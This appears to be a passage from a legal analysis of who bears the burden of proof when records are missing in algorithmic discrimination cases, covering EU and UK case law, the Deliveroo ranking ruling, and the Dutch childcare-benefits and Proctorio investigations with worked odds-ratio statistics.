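| California's testing rule | No testing is relevant evidence | The employer may struggle to prove what a test found | The same, and the employer may also have broken the four-year rule | The same, and the timing suggests a bad result |

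### Opaque systems and refused information in the EU

The EU's Court of Justice has mostly dealt with employers that would not or could not explain their decisions, rather than with lost evidence. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility. Employees could not see how their supplements were calculated. A union showed that, among 157 workers, men earned 6.85% more than women on average.

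The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Without this rule, women would have to find the cause of a pay difference that the employer had made impossible to trace. The same reasoning suits a model that sets pay in a way nobody can explain. It is less certain that a court would apply it to hiring, because a rejected applicant rarely has statistics comparable to average wages.

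A job applicant may ask the employer for information about the other applicants. In *Kelly* (2011), University College Dublin had refused a man a place on a social work course, and he wanted to see other candidates' applications and scoring sheets. The Court held that the EU's burden-of-proof rule gave him no right to them. But it told the Irish court to make sure that refusing disclosure did not undermine the rule's purpose, and to consider the other candidates' confidentiality.

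The Court went further in *Meister* (2012). Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer aged 45, applied to a German company for a job as a software developer. The company rejected her without an interview, advertised a similar job, and rejected her again. It never told her whom it had hired or why. The Court held that she had no right to that information, but that the company's refusal to give her any access to it could count towards a presumption of discrimination. A court could also consider that the company did not dispute her qualifications and had twice declined to interview her.

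When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Labour Court found that those facts were still not enough to suggest discrimination and ruled for the company. A refusal can strengthen a claimant's other evidence, but she cannot count on it to replace that evidence.

In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), a researcher in Vienna argued that an Austrian law disadvantaged women by letting universities keep part-time staff on fixed-term contracts for longer than full-time staff. The Court held that if figures for the specific workers affected were unavailable or hard to get, she could rely on general labour-market statistics about who works part time.

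General statistics are useful for that kind of rule because they show who works part time. They are much less useful for a scoring model. A claimant may know that 40% of local payroll clerks belong to group B, but she still does not know how many clerks in that group scored below 70. Her argument would be stronger if the employer used a criterion whose pattern across the population is known, such as an unbroken employment history.

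#### The Pay Transparency Directive

Under the EU's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, an employer that breaks certain duties must prove that it did not discriminate in pay, and the claimant does not first have to establish facts that suggest it did. These duties include telling applicants the starting pay or range, making pay criteria accessible, answering workers' requests for average pay by sex and, for larger employers, reporting pay gaps. The rule does not apply if the employer proves that the breach was "manifestly unintentional and of a minor character".

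EU countries had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers only pay discrimination between women and men, so it would not help an applicant whom a model rejected because of her ethnicity. In the pay cases it does cover, it removes the advantage of not collecting data. An employer that has never compared men's and women's pay cannot answer a worker's request for the averages, so it has to disprove discrimination that it has never checked for.

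#### The Bologna ruling on Deliveroo

In December 2020, a labour court in Bologna applied the ordinary burden-of-proof rules to an algorithm. The food delivery company Deliveroo had ranked its Italian riders by how reliably they attended the sessions they booked and how often they worked at busy times. Higher-ranked riders could book sessions first. A rider who cancelled less than 24 hours ahead, or did not log in, risked a lower ranking whatever the reason.

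Three trade unions argued that this penalised riders who went on strike. They did not produce figures for how many strikers had lost work, but the court found indirect discrimination because the ranking rules could put strikers at a disadvantage. Deliveroo did not explain exactly how it calculated the rankings, and the court counted this against the company. The court also noted that Deliveroo corrected a rider's ranking after an accident at work or a platform fault, so it could take the reason for an absence into account when it chose to.

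The company had stopped using the ranking before the ruling but still had to pay €50,000 in damages. The ruling shows how to challenge an algorithm without its code or records, but it depended on written rules and riders' experience, which may reveal nothing about a model that learns its own criteria from data.

### Efobi and common sense in the UK

Kenneth Efobi, a Royal Mail postman born in Nigeria, applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at the company. Royal Mail called as witnesses two managers who knew how its recruitment worked, but nobody who had rejected him. In *Royal Mail Group v. Efobi*, the UK Supreme Court considered whether the employment tribunal should have drawn an adverse inference from the absence of those decision-makers. The court also confirmed that the claimant bears the initial burden of proof.

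The court held that tribunals should use common sense and need no special legal test. They should consider whether a witness was available, what relevant evidence they could have given, what other evidence there was on the point, and how much the point mattered to the case. The tribunal had been entitled to draw no inference against Royal Mail.

A tribunal could approach missing data in much the same way. If an employer uses screening software but cannot produce any scores, the tribunal might ask whether the employer ever had them, what they would have shown and whether the supplier has a copy. English courts can also presume that evidence was unfavourable to a party that deliberately destroyed it.

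UK law used to give claimants more help. Until April 2014, they could send an employer a standard questionnaire, and the Equality Act expressly allowed a tribunal to draw an inference if the employer answered evasively or did not reply within eight weeks. Parliament repealed that procedure. Claimants can still ask questions, and a tribunal can still consider a refusal to answer, but the Act no longer sets a deadline.

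*Danfoss*, *Schuch-Ghannadan* and the Bologna ruling turn on what the claimant can find out or the employer can explain, so their reasoning applies whatever the cause of the gap. The cause matters more under the other European rules. *Kelly*, *Meister* and *Efobi* did not concern deleted data, so the table applies their reasoning to new facts:

| Response | Never collected | Lawfully deleted | Lost in breach of a retention duty | Destroyed after a dispute was foreseeable |
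|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kelly* and *Meister* | Little weight if the employer explains what it does have | Little weight if it can prove its deletion schedule | May support a presumption alongside other facts | Stronger support for a presumption |
| Pay Transparency Directive | Burden moves if the employer needed the data for one of the listed duties | Burden moves only if a listed duty goes unmet | The same; breaking another retention rule is not enough | The same; a deliberate breach cannot use the exception |
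| *Efobi* | Inference unlikely unless a sensible employer would have had the data | Inference unlikely | Depends on the explanation and the other evidence | Inference likely if the destruction was deliberate |

### The argument for putting the burden on whoever controlled the records

American courts mostly ask whether an employer's conduct shows that it feared the evidence. *Danfoss* and the Pay Transparency Directive rest on a different idea, that the party in control of the information should bear the risk of its absence. The argument has five steps:

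1. An organisation decides what its systems record and how long it keeps the records.
2. A rejected applicant usually cannot fill the gap, because she never had the other applicants' scores or results.
3. Keeping a basic decision record generally costs the organisation much less than proving a case without one costs the applicant.
4. If gaps harm only applicants, an organisation that fears what its records would show has a reason not to keep them.
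5. When evidence is missing, one side must bear the risk of a wrong decision, and it should be the side that could have prevented the gap.

If a claimant has some evidence of discrimination and the organisation lacks a record it should have kept, the organisation should have to prove that it did not discriminate.

US law already accepts this reasoning for wages. The Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), which the court cited in *Hicks v. Gates Rubber Company*, covers workers whose employer did not keep proper records of their hours. If they prove that they did unpaid work and produce enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of its amount, the employer must supply precise figures or show that the estimate is unreasonable. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at a meat plant estimated their unrecorded time using averages from 744 videotaped observations.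 A similar rule for hiring might let an applicant rely on proxy estimates of ethnicity unless the employer produced better data.

Initial evidence is harder for a rejected applicant to find than it was for the workers in those cases. The workers could at least testify that they had worked, while the applicant can testify that she applied but not that the software treated her group worse.

In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020), the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa goes further and proposes that an employer's failure to audit its hiring software and correct any disparate impact could serve as prima facie evidence of intentional discrimination. Ajunwa calls this "discrimination per se", by analogy with the rule in accident cases that breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence. *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021) also proposes a duty to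 conduct internal and external audits and to keep records of job applications.

The duties to audit and keep records follow from the argument about control, but the inference of intent is harder to defend. A small employer might fail to audit its software because it trusts the supplier or has never heard of bias audits, and neither reason suggests that it wanted to discriminate. Its failure to audit is a better reason to make it disprove a disparate impact than to infer intent. However, Ajunwa's proposal would give employers a stronger incentive to audit.

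#### Innocent loss

A server failure can destroy records that would have cleared the employer. The argument about control depends on the employer having been able to prevent the loss, though it does not require that the employer be guilty. The committee note to Rule 37(e) lists floods and failures of cloud services as events that may be outside a party's control, and suggests that courts consider how well the party had guarded against them.

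Requiring an initial showing from the claimant also reduces the risk of injustice. Suppose 100 employers lose their records by accident and 20 of them had discriminated. Presuming that all 100 discriminated would be wrong about 80 of them. Suppose also that claimants can produce some other evidence of a disparity against 16 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80. A presumption limited to those 24 employers would be right about 16 of them, and the other 8 could still try to rebut it.

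#### Deletion required by privacy law

It would be unreasonable to penalise an employer for deleting ethnicity labels on the date data protection law required. The inference from missing records depends on the employer having chosen how long to keep them, and in this case it did not. But data protection law usually allows employers to keep records until the deadline for claims, and to keep aggregate totals after that. A court could therefore ask whether the employer kept what it lawfully could, and draw no inference if it did.

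#### An incentive not to collect

If courts penalise only the loss of records, an employer can avoid the penalty by never creating any. The EEOC's retention rule has this weakness. Section 4(D), California's testing rule and the Pay Transparency Directive avoid it by attaching consequences to missing information whether or not it ever existed.

Those consequences are more appropriate for some missing records than for others. An employer has no good reason not to store its pass mark or model version, but demographic data can be missing for good reason. A rule that presumed discrimination whenever this data was missing would punish lenders for obeying Regulation B, and would punish employers because applicants declined to answer.

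Testing creates a similar problem, because an audit that finds a disparity gives claimants evidence. Ogletree Deakins advises employers to keep analysing their data, but to do so under attorney-client privilege, which generally lets them withhold the results. An employer in California that does this may have to choose between keeping the findings secret and relying on the audit as proof of its good conduct, since it normally cannot do both.

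#### Records that only a supplier holds

When a supplier holds the scores, the employer may have had no practical control over them. But the employer chose the supplier, signed the contract and could have asked for a regular export, none of which the applicant could do. The argument therefore still supports placing the risk on the employer rather than the applicant. The employer may be able to recover its losses from the supplier if the contract allows.

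This is harsher on a small employer that had to accept standard terms than on an employer that could negotiate. It also works less well when the supplier is the defendant. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the employers have many of the results and Workday has the scores, so neither could have kept a complete record alone. A court could reasonably hold each company responsible for the records it controlled, but it would need another justification to apply a presumption against Workday because of what its customers deleted.

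Finally, suppose the employer told its supplier in writing to preserve the scores, but the supplier deleted them. Under Rule 37(e), the applicant gets no inference, because the employer has probably taken reasonable steps and certainly did not intend to deprive anyone of evidence. If the scores had set employees' pay and a court followed *Danfoss*, the employer would still have to explain why women earned less on average, and its written instruction to the supplier would not help it do so.

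## Two Dutch investigations followed from data request to decision

Under EU law, an organisation must disprove discrimination once a claimant establishes enough facts to presume it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) applied this rule in two cases, one against a tax authority and one against a university. In both, the organisation held most of the records. The Institute hears discrimination complaints much as a court would, but its rulings are not binding, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023).

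### The childcare benefits investigation

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards childcare costs. The tax authority's benefits department pays it in advance and sets the final amount later. For years, if the department decided that it had overpaid a parent, the law required it to reclaim the whole excess, whatever the hardship. A parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice" in 2020, and the government resigned. The state has since spent more than €9 billion on compensation, according to DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission's push* (2026).

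The inquiry did not establish whether the department had treated some groups more harshly than others. The Dutch data protection authority had found that the department's risk model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, and that fraud investigators sometimes searched for particular nationalities. From December 2020, several dozen parents of foreign descent complained to the Institute. In spring 2021, the Institute decided to examine the department's decisions as a whole before ruling on any individual complaint. It published the results in September 2022 in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2022).

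#### Getting the data

The Institute requested data on everyone who had received the allowance in 2014 (527,838 people) or 2018 (664,036 people). Many of the complaints concerned 2014. The Institute added 2018 for comparison because it was the last full year before the highest administrative court softened the rules on repayment.

According to an English account published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the first data took about five months to arrive even though the department cooperated. The Institute's staff first had to find out what data existed and how the department's checks worked. They then asked another part of the tax authority for more data, which took about as long to arrive. They had everything in February 2022, 14 months after the first complaints.

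Data protection rules meant the data could not leave the tax authority's systems, so the investigators worked at its premises on its laptops. The authority's data staff had assembled the dataset, so the investigators depended on them to include everyone. The Institute let the authority review its code, which should have made it harder to dispute the calculations later, but did not show the authority its conclusions before publication.

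#### Defining the groups

The Institute had to define its groups using the data the tax authority could supply. It counted people as being of foreign descent if they met any of these conditions:

- They had only foreign nationality.
- They had Dutch nationality and another one.
- They had come to the Netherlands after 1 January 1989, judging by when they received a citizen service number.

Everyone else counted as being of Dutch descent. The dates in the register went back only to 1989, so a parent who immigrated in 1980 and now had only Dutch nationality was in the Dutch group. A parent born in the Netherlands to immigrants was also in this group if the parent had no second nationality. If the department treated these parents like others of foreign descent, the Institute's figures understate the disparity.

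The data protection authority had found that the department broke the law by recording parents' second nationalities. The Institute needed the same kind of information to determine whether people with two nationalities had fared worse.

The groups also had to correspond to a legally protected characteristic. For social benefits, Dutch equal treatment law covers race but not nationality. The data protection authority, applying different legislation, had found discrimination by nationality, not race. The Institute interpreted race to include descent and national or ethnic origin, relying partly on *Feryn*, the case about the employer who would not hire "immigrants".

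Two later rulings by the EU's Court of Justice raise some doubt about this. The court held that treating citizens of EU and associated countries differently from everyone else was not racial discrimination, because it did not single out a particular ethnic origin. The Institute replied that those cases compared different groups, and that Dutch law gives more protection than the EU minimum.

### From a table to an odds ratio

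For each kind of check, the Institute made a contingency table, which counts how many people in each group did and did not experience an outcome. One rule selected parents with large allowances for closer examination. The Institute's report gives percentages, not the size of each group, but the figures imply that about 15% of recipients in 2018 were of foreign descent. The table for that rule would therefore have looked roughly like this:

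| 2018 | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign descent | 2,170 | 99,830 | 102,000 |
| Dutch descent | 3,430 | 558,570 | 562,000 |

A chi-square test compares these counts with those expected if descent made no difference. The rule selected about 0.84% of all recipients, so the expected number of people of foreign descent is about 860, but the rule selected 2,170. For each of the four cells, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides it by the expected count. The four results add up to about 2,400, and a total above 3.84 is conventionally significant. For a table of this size, the total is the square of the number of standard errors, the measure used for the employer's 1,000 applicants.

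All the Institute's comparisons were statistically significant, but with so many people even a gap between 18.0% and 18.3% would have been significant. So the Institute also calculated odds ratios. The odds of selection are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. For the large-allowance rule, they were 2,170 ÷ 99,830 for people of foreign descent and 3,430 ÷ 558,570 for people of Dutch descent. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.5. The Institute's exact figure was 3.52.

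| Outcome | 2014: foreign / Dutch descent | Odds ratio | 2018: foreign / Dutch descent | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the risk model | 2.69% / 0.33% | 8.39 | 0.91% / 0.16% | 5.74 |
| Selected for a large allowance | 2.63% / 0.48% | 5.60 | 2.13% / 0.61% | 3.52 |
| Included in an organised-fraud investigation | 1.05% / 0.07% | 16.10 | Programme ended | – |
| Checked before the final award | 16.56% / 10.37% | About 1.7 | 21.17% / 17.82% | About 1.2 |
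| Labelled as intent or gross negligence | 3.25% / 0.48% | 6.99 | 0.27% / 0.05% | 5.08 |
| Listed on the fraud blacklist | 7.82% / 1.59% | 5.25 | 4.77% / 1.27% | 3.90 |

The Institute describes an odds ratio as how many times more often something happened to one group. This is nearly right for rare outcomes, but when outcomes are common, the odds ratio exaggerates the difference between groups. In 2014 the department selected 21.38% of people of foreign descent for at least one of the four kinds of check, compared with 11.03% of people of Dutch descent. The first rate is 1.9 times the second, but the odds ratio is 2.19.

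#### Deciding what counts as a large disparity

The Court of Justice's rulings give little guidance on how large a disparity must be, so the Institute imagined two groups of equal size, one of foreign descent and one of Dutch descent. With an odds ratio of 3.52, people of foreign descent would make up 3.52 ÷ 4.52, or 78%, of those selected. In reality, they made up only about 39% of those the rule selected, because far more recipients were of Dutch descent.

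According to Equinet's account, the Institute considered a shift of more than 25 points from an even split significant, which is equivalent to an odds ratio above 3. This is a demanding standard. The employer in the earlier example, which advanced 30% of group A and 22% of group B, fell below the American four-fifths threshold but would have an odds ratio of only 1.5, or a 60/40 split.

The disparity in checks before the final award did not meet this standard. The Institute counted it anyway, because under *Seymour-Smith* a smaller disparity can count if it persists. Its evidence of persistence was weak, since it had data from only two years, which were four years apart.

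The Institute also checked whether family circumstances could explain the results. In 2014 the odds ratio for being selected for any check was 1.89 among men and 2.16 among women. It was 2.77 for parents who used childminders and 2.09 for those who used childcare centres. Family size also made little difference. The Institute called this a rough first analysis, and it did not include income. The allowance depends partly on income, so a rule that selects large allowances might affect people of foreign descent more often simply because they earn less, which could explain the disparity without justifying it.

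### How the Institute handled gaps in the data

Parents who received the label "intent or gross negligence" could not get a repayment plan based on what they could afford. Between 2012 and 2019 the department gave the label automatically to people whose debts exceeded a certain amount. A later sample suggested that about 94% of the labels were unjustified.

The department had no database field for the label. Officials had typed it into free-text notes in no standard form, so the dataset had to be built by searching those notes, which Equinet says was done manually. The Institute warned that the search could miss people who had the label and include people who did not. It used the results because they followed the same pattern as the other figures, with people of foreign descent doing worse in both years and the gap wider in 2014.

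This is reassuring but does not rule out a shared bias. False matches that were equally common in both groups would make the odds ratio too low. But the department checked people of foreign descent more often, so their files may have contained more notes and therefore more chances of a false match, which would make the odds ratio too high. Reading a random sample of files from each group would have shown how often the search was wrong. Still, with odds ratios of 6.99 and 5.08, the errors would have to be large and very uneven between the groups to remove the disparity.

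The fraud blacklist was incomplete in another way. It contained almost 250,000 people, but the Institute could check only whether recipients of the childcare allowance were on it. In 2018, 12,001 recipients were. They were not a random sample of the blacklist, although the Institute called them a sample, so they are better evidence about parents who received the allowance than about everyone on the list. A parent may also have been added years before or after claiming, or because of another benefit or tax.

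The Institute also simplified the data on checks. For some kinds of check, its dataset recorded how many times each person was selected, but the analysis counted only whether they were selected at least once. If people of foreign descent were more often selected repeatedly, the published figures leave out that part of the disadvantage.

### From the statistics to individual cases

The Institute concluded that the facts were enough to presume indirect discrimination on grounds of race. It did not investigate why the rates differed. The tax authority could still rebut the presumption in each case by proving that the disparity had nothing to do with descent, or that its methods were justified.

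*Vragen van het lid Heite* (Heite and Achahbar, 2024), in which the state secretary for finance answers a member of parliament's questions, summarises the six individual cases the Institute had decided by November 2024. The Institute found unlawful indirect discrimination in all six, but no direct discrimination. The authority had failed to prove that it could not have achieved its aim by less drastic means. In the sixth case, the authority no longer contested indirect discrimination.

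The Institute also extended the presumption to cases it had not measured. The presumption now covers complaints about years other than 2014 and 2018, and parents who have a foreign surname or a child of non-Dutch descent. The statistics do not show that parents with foreign surnames fared worse, and those with only Dutch nationality might well have been in the Dutch group in the original analysis. It is still plausible that officials treated such parents as foreign, and the Institute had included recent immigrants partly because their names might identify them.

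#### When the file is incomplete

For each complaint, the benefits department reconstructs what it did from the data still available. Achahbar does not say whether missing documents changed the result of any of the six cases, but such gaps would affect the two kinds of claim differently. To prove indirect discrimination, a parent can rely on the statistics and mainly needs to show that they belong to the group and went through one of the practices. If the file no longer explains why the department acted, the department's justification is harder to prove.

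In a direct discrimination claim, a gap in the records is more likely to hurt the parent, because the outcome can depend on one document. In a case the Institute decided in 2016, four men of Somali and Ethiopian descent complained that a municipality had investigated their welfare benefits because of their origin. In one man's file, an investigator had written that some Somalis were known to claim benefits in the Netherlands while living in England. The Institute found direct discrimination in his case but not in the other three, and he would probably have lost too without that passage.

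Some parents suspect discrimination although their files contain no sign of it. The government and the Institute have agreed that these parents can take their complaints to the Institute, but without other evidence they will find it hard to prove more than indirect discrimination.

### Robin Pocornie and the exam software

Robin Pocornie, a Black student of bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, took her exams at home in 2020–21 because of the pandemic. The university used software from Proctorio to prevent cheating. Before showing students the questions, the software checked through the webcam that someone was there. Pocornie said she often got the messages "face not found" or "room too dark", and that the software sometimes shut her out during an exam, so she had to log in again. She took exams with a lamp shining in her face.

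The university denied discrimination. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the university considered an unstable internet connection a better explanation. Pocornie took her complaint to the Institute with help from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch organisation.

#### The interim finding

In December 2022 the Institute found enough facts to presume discrimination, the first time this had happened in a case about an algorithm. It explained its reasons in *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2022). Both sides agreed that the software had inconvenienced Pocornie several times, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin. She had no effective way to examine the software, so the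 Institute let her rely on this general evidence, as the Court of Justice had allowed in similar cases.

The university had already offered a study and log data in reply. An outside party had carried out the study for the supplier, but it was not public and the Institute could not examine it. The university said the log data showed that Pocornie had not had exceptional trouble. The Institute considered the data incomplete because they lacked a sufficient comparison with other students, and it gave the university ten weeks to provide more.

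#### The final decision

In October 2023 the Institute ruled that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) reports that the university had analysed login data and found that she did not have significantly more problems than other students taking the same exam. The Institute accepted this finding and attributed one slow verification and a restart to causes unrelated to her skin colour, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses.

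The Institute did find that the university had handled her complaint badly. The university had waited seven months to deal with it, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). The Institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on information from Proctorio.

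Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights tech November 2023* (2023), from a Dutch digital rights group, called the university's evidence "(supposedly) statistical proof". There is good reason for caution, because comparing one student with everyone else does not show whether the software works equally well for everyone. Suppose 200 students take an exam:

| | Had to restart | Students | Rate |
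|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| Lighter skin | 18 | 180 | 10% |

A student with darker skin who had to restart once would be one of 24 students who did, 18 of whom have lighter skin. Her experience would look ordinary, even though her group's rate was three times that of students with lighter skin. To find this disparity, an investigator would need both the logs and each student's skin colour.

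A login record would also not show that a student had to shine a lamp on her face to pass the check, and she may pass as quickly as everyone else. The Institute said its decision did not rule out that Proctorio or similar software could discriminate in other situations.

### What each side needed from the other

| | Childcare benefits | Exam software |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the presumption | The department's selection rates for all recipients in two years | General research on face detection, plus agreement that Pocornie had had problems |
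| Evidence that decided the case | The department could not prove that its methods were necessary | The university's logs, which compared Pocornie with other students |
| What remained unknown | Why the rates differed | Whether students with darker skin had more problems than others |

The parents could not have produced the selection rates themselves, though they might have established a presumption of discrimination from other evidence. The data protection authority had already criticised the use of nationality, and Statistics Netherlands found that almost half of the applicants the government had recognised as victims were born outside the country. But that figure does not measure how often the department checked each group. The Institute could demand the department's data, which provided much stronger evidence.

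Pocornie established a presumption of discrimination without the university's logs, using general research on face detection. That research was weaker evidence than the department's own selection rates, and it left the university more room to show that her case was different. To rebut the university's evidence from the logs, her side would have needed the other students' records, along with information about their skin colour. Naomi Appelman, who chairs the Racism and Technology Center, said the case showed how hard it is to prove legally that an algorithm discriminates.

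The university also needed its logs. If it had deleted them after the exams, it would probably have lost, because it would have had little evidence except a confidential study that the Institute had already found inadequate.

### The debate over a mandatory discrimination test

The benefits scandal also led the Dutch parliament to set up a State Commission Against Discrimination and Racism in 2022. The commission developed a discrimination test (*discriminatietoets*), in which a public body holds four group sessions to look for ways its own processes might treat people unfairly. The customs service, the city of Arnhem and the student-finance agency DUO tried the test in 2024. DUO's risk score had disadvantaged students with a migration background.

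Parliament passed a motion calling for all public service providers to use the test, but in May 2026 the home affairs minister, Pieter Heerma, decided to keep it voluntary. DutchNews reports that he considered the test too new, thought making it compulsory could weaken its effect, and noted that some bodies already have their own methods. About 40 public bodies had used it in the previous six months, and the ministry plans to spend more than €4.3 million promoting it by 2030. The commission argues that without mandatory self-assessment, scandals like the one over childcare benefits will happen again.

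Heerma's concern about compulsion is reasonable, because officials who have to attend may treat the sessions as a formality. But the bodies most likely to volunteer are probably those that already take discrimination seriously. The test also cannot replace measurement. Group sessions might have led the benefits department to question its use of nationality, but someone had to compare its decisions by group to find the odds ratio of 8.39, and the four sessions do not require that comparison.
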